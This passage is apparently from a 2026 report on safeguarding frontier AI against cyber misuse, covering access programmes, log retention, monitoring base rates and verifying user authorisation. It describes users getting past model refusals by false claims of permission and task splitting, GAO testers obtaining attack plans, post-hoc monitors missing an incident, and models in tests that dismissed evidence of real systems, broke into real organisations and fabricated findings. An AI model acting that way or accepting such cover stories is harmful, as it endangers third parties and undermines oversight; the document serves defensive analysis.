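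On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected organisations based on whether an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also gained access.

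Anthropic chose members by how much damage an attack on them would do, rather than through an application scheme. This put the model where repairs were most valuable and kept the group small, but it left out most defenders. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, and admitted in June that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

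Anthropic first responded by releasing Fable 5 later that month with most cyber work blocked. After the government relaxed its export controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. In August it made Mythos 5's scans available to business customers through Claude Security. In October it merged its programmes, moving the Glasswing members to Specialized Access and letting others, including individual bug hunters, apply for Mythos-class models. In April, models of that class had gone to about 50 chosen organisations.

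The newest version of the restricted model is no longer a separate model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use with stricter safeguards. So the restrictions on Mythos users protect the public only as well as Fable's classifiers do. Someone who gets past those classifiers can use some of the same abilities without an application, a company device or an approved network.

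### Findings that leave and people who let others in

Even a well-run environment has to release some information, since a vulnerability report is useless if nobody outside the model's workspace can read it. Network controls can stop a program from sending files to an unknown server, but they cannot stop an employee from remembering a flaw or photographing a screen. Once a finding or exploit code has left the environment, the provider cannot control where anyone uses it.

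Anthropic treated its findings as dangerous. For many vulnerabilities still unrepaired in April, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that hides the details but can later prove the company had them. This keeps the details out of the public announcement, but the people repairing the vulnerabilities still need them.

Every new partner also adds people who might misuse access or lose control of it. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, about 5,000 people could prompt the model directly. Most would be security staff with good reasons to use it, but any one of them could share access with an outsider.

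Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Glasswing began and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and on documentation its reporters had seen. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account, added that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

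Anthropic told CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had so far detected no breach beyond that environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It does not appear to have published the outcome. If Bloomberg's account is right, the outsiders had access for about two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The weak point was on Anthropic's side, so stricter checks on Glasswing's customers would not have fixed it.

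Attackers also target the outside organisations that test models. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator with access to unreleased models, disclosed two incidents. In one, in March, an attacker stole a METR API key from an application that a researcher had put online. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and the developer had donated the credits, so there was no unexpected bill.

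In May, after a tip-off, METR found hackers probing its public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing their logins. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR believes that neither these hackers nor the March thief reached a restricted model. The thief got only public models because the stolen key belonged to a researcher who had no access to anything more sensitive, which is a good argument for dividing access within organisations as well as between them.

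METR's records were less well separated. A database meant for results from public models also contained some output from sensitive ones, and a bug in a public website made it possible in principle to read these records. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it.

### When the settings are wrong

A controlled environment also depends on somebody configuring it correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet. The resulting break-ins happened while Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, were measuring what the models could do. No customer was misusing the models, and nobody involved intended to attack a real organisation.

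The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. It told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. In one incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public library, and the package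 ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it about an hour later. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the break-ins either. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, so the earliest break-in happened about six months before anyone discovered the problem. The records existed throughout, but Anthropic's automated reviews generally took place afterwards and covered only a sample of them.

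Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents mainly as operational failures and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was partly to blame, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued the task. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

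The failure is worrying for misuse because few other safeguards backed up the one setting that failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A hostile employee at a partner organisation could exploit the same kind of mistake, and would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to check the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model which systems it may access, and to monitor it live so they can stop a run that goes beyond those systems. Before the real test, testers should ask the model to try to escape, under supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.

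Live monitoring matters because reviewing the records later can fail too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, those that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Those that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 in their everyday defensive work.

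## Activity logs, retention and the search for misuse

Anthropic could find a January break-in half a year later because it had kept the records of its tests. Likewise, a provider can look for customer misuse it missed at the time only if somebody still has the usage log. OpenAI's API log can hold prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier scores. Account details, billing information and usage statistics are a separate category of data, which does not include the text of prompts or answers.

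### From a request to a ban

Suppose a user asks a model to help exploit a flaw in a web server. A classifier scores the request for risk, and can also score the answer as the model writes it. The provider can set two thresholds for that score. If the score is above the higher threshold, the system refuses or, as with Fable 5, passes the request to a less capable model. If the score falls between the two, the system answers but flags the exchange for later review. If it is below the lower threshold, the exchange is only logged.

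The lower threshold can be fairly generous, because a wrong flag doesn't interrupt the user's work. Someone still has to spend time reviewing it, so providers have a reason to let software sort the flags first. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes a system of this kind that monitors OpenAI's own models, rather than its users, for dangerous behaviour. Classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools it used. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. A provider could check users' conversations with the same two steps, although an AI agent can do a lot in half an hour.

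Human review comes after the automated checks, if it happens at all. When one of Anthropic's approved reviewers opens a customer's retained conversation, a tamper-proof log records the access, and the reviewer cannot suppress the entry. The reviewer then has to decide what the software could not, such as whether an exploit belongs to a university exercise, an authorised test or a crime.

The provider's response should depend on how serious the conduct is and how sure the reviewer is. De Mello Barreto describes responses ranging from warnings to access restrictions to bans. The provider can also withdraw a verified security user's special permissions and leave the ordinary account open. In a few cases it may refer the user to the police.

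### Blocking at once and searching later

Real-time blocking is the only part of this process that can keep an answer from the user. It has to finish while the user waits, usually using little more than the current conversation. A later search can compare thousands of conversations, but by then the user has the answers, so it mainly limits what the user can do next.

Some misuse can be detected only by searching activity logs later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' login details. If someone uses a payroll company's key to produce exploit code, for example, a reviewer needs to know how the key was used before to see that its use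 has changed.

Attackers who use several AI agents create a similar problem. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that examined a single session would have covered only a fragment of the attack, so catching it requires a stateful monitor and a stored history.

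### What zero data retention rules out

Under zero data retention, the provider can still screen and block individual requests. But if a classifier passes the first 99 steps of an attack and flags the hundredth, the provider cannot go back and read the earlier steps. It also cannot check whether anyone used a newly discovered trick last month.

The name slightly overstates the arrangement, because Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers even for these customers. If its automated systems flag a chat, it may also keep the text for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Providers can therefore keep some of the material that already looks suspicious, but they lose the harmless-looking requests around it, which they would need to search for patterns.

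Only some business customers could ever choose zero retention. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI never offered it on its consumer plans. Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans before it introduced the 30-day rule, so the rule changed nothing for those users.

That rule covers every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so far, including the 5.2 models of November 2026. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. A company can accept retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, but those others can use only models that the rule doesn't cover. For instance, its programmers could use Fable while its lawyers stay on an older model.

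Anthropic has also exempted some organisations from retention. In September it promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until its new system for customer-held records was ready. An organisation with an exemption can also use all the models in the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without leaving a stored history. This gap is strange because those models have weaker cyber safeguards than the public ones. The exempt organisations may well be trustworthy, but Anthropic introduced retention partly because thieves steal credentials from such organisations.

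OpenAI normally keeps its API log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs the log to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of the log, but OpenAI can make exceptions for particular models and customers. Under one form of exception, OpenAI encrypts the content it stores, and staff may read it only if the law requires them to. Under another, used only to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

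OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before either change takes effect. The notice is fair to an honest business, but it also gives a dishonest one time to stop or move elsewhere.

Google's 2025 policy for its Gemini API was to keep prompts and answers for 55 days to look for abuse, longer than either company. When customers use Anthropic's strongest models on Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the 30-day records normally stay in Google's environment. Members of the Cyber Verification Program have to switch on data sharing with Anthropic on that platform.

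### Letting the customer hold the records

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and released it as a public beta in November. The system keeps an activity history for monitoring software to search, but stores it with the customer. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 organisations, many from regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. These organisations generally accepted the case for monitoring, but strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents. Their own staff already had clearance to see it.

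When every option is switched on, prompts and answers go to cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer. Automated systems then search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team must find the conversations in its own records and decide what happened. On Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the models, the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, runs the monitoring. Customers pay for the storage and lose some features, including batch processing, which handles large numbers of requests together.

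OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with the 30-day rule Anthropic then applied to businesses. In OpenAI's system, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers who want to appeal can send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

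| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Can software search across requests? | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Older zero data retention | Nobody, apart from some flagged material | No | Some flagged material |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | Yes | No conversations |
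| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Yes | Category and severity of an alert |

According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go straight to customers, whose staff "take it from there". This design works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know and can cancel the key within minutes. The design works less well if the customer is the offender, or if the offender works in the security team that receives the alerts. OpenAI's label lets the provider act without the customer's cooperation, but gives it little evidence to act on.

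Front companies may have trouble getting into either scheme, because both are for eligible or approved organisations. A patient attacker is harder to exclude, because requests spread over a period longer than Anthropic's rolling window could escape it. Anthropic has not said how long that window is. Customers also take on investigative work that the provider used to do. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero retention moves this burden rather than removing it. A large bank can handle the work more easily than a small software firm.

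### When almost every alarm is false

Most of the flags that investigators review will be wrong, because malicious users are so rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The detector will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

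Let *p* be the share of users who are malicious, *h* the share of malicious users that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest users that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In the example *p* is 0.00001, so false flags far outnumber true ones unless *f* is also tiny.

| Malicious users caught | Honest users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
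|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Catching every offender hardly raises the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false alarms raises it a lot. Even with one false alarm per 100,000 honest users, slightly more than half the flags are wrong.

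This makes automatic bans hard to justify. With the first detector, the provider would ban about 111 innocent people for every offender. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would still ban 11. Automatically blocking a response is easier to defend, since a mistake deprives the user of one answer rather than an account that a business may depend on.

Human review is possible but takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes a flag, the first detector would create nearly 1,700 hours of work, or most of a year for one person. The detector with the 0.01% rate would create about 180 hours. In both cases, reviewers would not see the ten offenders the detector missed.

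A second automated check can shorten the queue. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, a reviewer receives 81 offenders and 100 innocent users, so about 45% of the cases are real. However, the second check drops nine offenders whom the first one flagged. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both confuse penetration testing with crime, the second one will remove few of those false flags.

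Searching a smaller group also helps. Suppose all 100 offenders were among 50,000 users who had asked for advanced cyber help. The original detector would then wrongly flag about 50 people, and 64% of its flags would be correct. Access tiers could help by gathering much of the legitimate high-risk work in one place, but offenders who don't want to be vetted will stay outside them.

The example counts users, but a classifier usually scores requests, so an honest person's chance of being flagged grows with each request. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random, an honest person who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors are unlikely to be random, and will probably fall most often on security researchers and virologists, because their normal work resembles misuse. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against anyone, and especially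 against these researchers.

### How long campaigns run before anyone notices

Providers' threat reports describe campaigns that lasted from weeks to months. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a Chinese attacker who used Claude in a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Detection probably took nine months at most, since the attacker may not have used Claude from the first day, but that is still a long time for an account to remain useful.

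Anthropic responded faster to a Chinese state-backed group that directed Claude against about 30 organisations. It detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days working out its extent, and banned accounts as it found them. But the group had already been active for some time before detection, and ten days is a long time in a campaign where an AI agent does most of the work.

The cases described earlier vary just as much. METR's stolen key was used for three weeks, while the January break-in went unnoticed for about six months.

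All these figures come from campaigns that somebody eventually found. A person who asks a few dozen careful questions and leaves may never appear in a threat report, so the published cases probably make detection look faster and more reliable than it is. These cases also tend to involve heavy users, who leave more of a pattern to find.

With a 30-day log, how much of a campaign the provider can review depends on how soon it detects it. The provider can read the whole history of a campaign it finds within three weeks, but if detection takes nine months, only the last month remains, plus any conversations it flagged along the way. A longer retention period would help with slow campaigns, but the provider would also store far more of everyone else's conversations.

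### What a log is good for after the harm

Even when a log fails to stop an attack, it can help investigators trace the attacker. Account details and payment records may connect one account to another, as they did in the distillation cases. Providers keep some of this information even under zero retention, because they need it for billing. Logged conversations also show what the attacker wanted and what the model supplied. They may also identify the targets, so the provider can warn an organisation that doesn't know it has an intruder.

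A log shows what an account did, but someone other than the owner may have been using the account. The log is more convincing as evidence if investigators can show that nobody altered it and that few people had access to it. When the customer holds the records, investigators first need the customer's cooperation or a legal order. That should be simple if the customer was robbed, and much harder if it has something to hide.

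The third use is to improve the safeguards. A confirmed attack gives engineers realistic examples of what their classifiers missed, which are hard to invent. Much of this benefit is lost under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because Anthropic does not use the customer-held conversations to train its models or classifiers. A bank's security team might therefore learn from a new trick used against the bank, while the classifiers protecting everyone else never improve as a result.

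### The argument over keeping logs

The privacy objection concerns lawful users, who make up almost everyone in the log. In the example with 10 million users, reviewers would have to look into the affairs of about 10,000 innocent people to find 90 offenders. De Mello Barreto argues that reading people's conversations with an AI is more intrusive than examining their bank records, because the conversations can directly reveal intimate thoughts and personal relationships.

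US law gives providers considerable freedom to access their users' communications. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts this access but makes exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, protecting the company's own rights and property, and emergencies. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies as proof of consent. De Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. That doubt is fair, since few users read the policies.

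A law that forced companies to keep logs would also raise a constitutional question, because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Two more rulings that decade held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily share with a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court protected the location records that phone companies hold. De Mello Barreto thinks blanket monitoring could be constitutionally suspect if courts treat AI conversations similarly.

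Some customers have already stayed away because of logging. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the 30-day retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models with private questions, also declined, refusing to run its verified tests rather than expose those questions. Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule.

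Storing conversations also exposes them to theft and court orders. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never had their data. The strongest argument for keeping no logs is that a court can override a company's promise to delete them.

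Short retention partly answers the objection. A thief who copies a 30-day log gets a month of conversations rather than years of them. But the 30-day limit doesn't apply to flagged material, which may stay on file for two years, and given the base rates, many flagged users will probably be innocent.

Automated review means fewer people read private conversations, but software still has to read them. The DeepLearning.AI article argues that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees to support the first promise. One is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot inspect. Another is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. Tetali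 acknowledges that appeals, security incidents and software updates remain difficult. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its system.

Letting customers keep the records is the best of the three replies for a bank or a hospital, which already has to guard sensitive files. But it divides one large store into many smaller ones, some of which will be less well protected than the provider's. It is also unclear whether a court could demand a customer's records in a lawsuit against the AI company.

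De Mello Barreto suggests further limits in case the government requires monitoring. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk. The law would set deletion dates, and the police could not use the records to pursue lesser offences. Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was being put to wider use, and people could sue if a company or the state misused their data. These limits would make the search less useful against fraud and ordinary hacking, but they suit the two dangers that best justify searching.

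Customer-held storage does not help people with personal accounts, who have no security team and no cloud storage under separate keys. They are probably the most likely to confide in a chatbot about their health or their marriage, and they depend on the provider's deletion schedule and the restraint of its reviewers.

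## How users hide what they intend

A reviewer who reads a whole conversation may still be unable to tell whether the user is committing a crime. Suppose two people ask a model, in the same words, to look for weaknesses in a hospital's booking website. One works for a testing firm that the hospital hired, and the other wants to steal patient records. Only the first has the hospital's permission, and the contract that grants it does not appear in the conversation.

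Users can lie in response to the model's questions about permission or ownership. Their purpose is even harder to establish, because there may be no record of it and it can change, for instance when a hired tester finds a valuable flaw and decides to sell it.

### Guessing without the deciding fact

*SudoBench* (2026) tests AI agents on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. When the models had no information about authorisation, the two requests looked identical to them. On average, they carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They carried out only the authorised request in 5.8%, presumably by chance. Making the models more cautious would only replace wrongly granted requests with wrongly refused ones.

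A user can claim to have permission, but this can make a refusal either less or more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused defenders more often when the request mentioned authorisation. It suggests that the explanation may signal a sensitive subject, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers. Earlier parts of the conversation can also affect the response. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which tested eight models on cybersecurity requests, describes one model that refused a direct request but complied with the same request after accepting a precedent earlier in the conversation. Neither the mention of authorisation nor the precedent established whether the user had permission.

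### Logs from the offenders' own machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat intelligence group, published a study of real offenders' prompt logs, which provides better evidence of how they use such claims. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs on the user's own computer, separate from the provider's usage log. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported that Talos obtained the logs it studied because hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

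Talos found no sophisticated tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Other users claimed to own the equipment, or described the work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag exercise. Some also used task splitting. Four of the cases show how far the claims could differ from the work:

| What the user claimed | What the records suggested | How the model responded |
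|---|---|---|
| Testing defences on a home network | A denial-of-service tool, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Built the basic tool, then objected |
| Emailing past members of an old website | Mailing lists from several unrelated sources | Objected, then accepted the claim |
| Taking part in a hacking contest | Live commercial services, including surveillance cameras | Found recordings and built a player for them |
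| Testing the user's own site or server | Some real consultancy work, but also attacks on systems outside the target | Refused some requests and carried out others |

In the first case, the model objected too late. It asked some questions about the target, accepted the answers and wrote the tool. It began to object only when the user wanted help with a growing number of connected devices, and by then the basic tool already worked. The objections still had some value, because this user understood little of the code and had to keep persuading the model to fix it. A better programmer could have finished the first version alone.

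The email case is more worrying because the model had evidence against the user's claim. It had described the plan as "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up to the site emailing them. The user then said the recipients were former members. The model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

Models sometimes responded with requests for proof of authorisation. One user received a warning that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and a request for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written statement of what the test covered. In another case, the model agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system. At other times, a user could get past an objection by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. One offender gave up on a model that kept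 refusing and switched to one without the usual safeguards, which did the work.

Talos also found people who appeared to be honest. One researcher with a private bug bounty engagement gave the model a list of permitted and forbidden targets, excluded types of flaw and rewards. The model helped catalogue more than 40 findings. A careful liar could write a similar list, and Talos acknowledges that it often could not tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. If investigators can't tell from the logs, a model has little chance of telling during the conversation.

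What users gained depended largely on their own skill. Novices could produce working malware but struggled to improve or repair it. Skilled users built large systems that automated much of an attack. One French-speaking user fell between these groups, with modest programming ability but more experience of running intrusions. With AI help, this person turned public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys, loaded it with 9,180 targets and apparently collected data from 54. Experienced users can probably also give more convincing cover stories, because they know how people describe real security tests.

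The Talos study is good evidence that a plain lie can work on several products, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such lies succeed. Its logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful offenders may have done better or worse. Nobody knows how many others tried the same lies, were refused and gave up.

### Federal investigators posing as ordinary users

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms at the time. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, an explosive attack meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released a month later, but did not reveal which platform produced which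 result.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes how the investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from published sources. When these failed on all four platforms, they improvised follow-up questions to each system's answers. They planned to stop a test after 24 working hours if it had produced nothing useful.

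Every platform's safeguards responded in some way, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO's investigators got past them every time. In under 12 hours, each platform produced a plan that GAO considered viable. Outside experts helped GAO check the plans, though Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported that some details were wrong, such as the locations of roads in one case.

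One company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended, according to Brinsa. The suspension could have hindered a second attempt, but the investigators already had what they wanted from the first.

Individual refusals are a poor measure of success because an offender can put up with hundreds of useless answers to get a few useful ones. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three fell short of its current policies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh on a discussion with one company, which had counted about a third of the responses as refusals, a third as harmless answers and others as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still obtained the information.

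The companies did not deny the basic problem. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. Google noted that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with every release. All four said their products had improved since the tests. This is plausible, given how often they release new models, but GAO's tests would have to be repeated to measure the improvement.

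One test per platform is too few to rank the companies or estimate a general failure rate. The testers were professional investigators posing as novices, and a real novice might have given up when the prepared prompts failed. GAO stressed that the information was not new and that the platforms had assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. But all four tests used AI, so GAO did not measure how long the investigators would have taken without it. Even so, four successes in four attempts would be surprising if the safeguards usually stopped persistent users.

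### Spies with a cover story

Some offenders have more to gain from a convincing lie and more resources to support it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-backed group that the company caught in September 2025. The group's operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing. They also split the operation into tasks that each looked routine.

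The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for a flaw to exploiting it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

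Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which reduced the advantage of automation.

The cover story worked long enough for the attacks to begin, but Anthropic found the campaign because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no human tester could have done by hand. This speed made Claude useful to the group but also made the group easier to notice, so a slower operation might have lasted longer.

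This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only activity on its own service. A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), found the same way of working among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. None of the cyberattacks in that report used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Stricter safeguards may explain this, but attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

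### Asking for proof of permission

Asking for proof at least forces a liar to prepare. In the Talos logs, it interrupted users who had picked a target but had no clear plan. An honest tester often has a contract or a bounty page to show, so the request can be easy to meet when there is time to answer it.

A model that receives a letter of authorisation usually can't call the person who supposedly signed it. A link to a bug bounty page proves that the programme exists, but not that the user will follow its rules. Even a record of genuine bounty payments doesn't prove that the user's intentions are honest. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could have offered the same kind of evidence as an honest researcher.

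Models can also misjudge what counts as proof. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested whether users could persuade a model that they were its developer. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all rejected the bare claim, correctly explaining that they had no way to verify it. The failures came later, when a model invented its own identity test and treated the result as proof, even though it had no employment records to check the answers against.

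The provider could check a letter by contacting the target's owner, using contact details that the user did not supply. This would expose most forged letters, but it would be slow, and doing it for every new target would take many employees. Organisations also often keep security tests secret from their own staff, so the person who answers may not know about a genuine test. Stolen accounts would remain a problem. In another of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen API key against further organisations for about three weeks.

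Stricter checks also hinder honest defenders, who may need help immediately during an attack and have no time to find a contract or rephrase a request. Nick Biasini of Talos, interviewed in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, said it was hard to see how models could support legitimate testers while keeping out criminals who want the same work done.

### Limiting tests to the user's own systems

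A provider could ask for evidence that the user controls the target system, rather than a document. For example, it could give the user a random code to place on the website or in the domain's public records, which normally requires an administrator's access. Companies that issue security certificates for websites use similar checks. Once the code appeared, the provider would let the model's tools connect only to that system.

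Requiring users to place a code on a target's website would probably have stopped the espionage group from using Claude for its first break-ins. Its operators could not have placed codes on 30 organisations' websites by naming a false employer and giving a friendly explanation. The requirement should also have stopped the user who claimed to be a contest player from using the model against live camera services.

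Software can enforce a limit such as a list of permitted addresses without judging anyone's motives. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, explains that a program can check with certainty whether an action stays within a budget or uses only permitted files and tools, but any judgement of what the user intends is an estimate.

The software also shouldn't leave the decision to the model. When *SudoBench* gave models information about what they had authority to do, the share of pairs they handled correctly in one group of tests rose from 4.9% to 51.8%, but they still got about half of them wrong.

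The check's main weakness is that someone can control a system without owning it. The user with nearly 2,000 Android TVs appeared to control them already, and an intruder with stolen administrator logins may be able to place a code as easily as the owner. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that used such logins to alter domain records at companies running hotel Wi-Fi. The check is therefore much better at preventing a first break-in than at stopping someone who already has access.

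The limit also has no effect on what people do with their own copies of software. An attacker can legitimately install a common program, ask the model to find a flaw in it, and then exploit the same flaw elsewhere without the model's help. If the model's tools run on the user's computer, the user may be able to redirect their connections, so the provider needs a controlled environment to enforce the limit properly.

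Many honest researchers would fail the check because they test systems that belong to other people. Bug bounty platforms could help by sending the provider a list of the systems each researcher may test. This list would be much harder to fake than one the researcher gives the model, as happened in the Talos study. Shared hosting would still be a problem, because several customers can use the same server and only one of them may have agreed to a test.

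None of this helps much outside cybersecurity. GAO's investigators could not have justified their questions about explosives by proving that they owned a website, and a biologist cannot prove ownership of a virus the way a website's owner can, by placing a code on the site.

### Comparing conduct with the stated purpose

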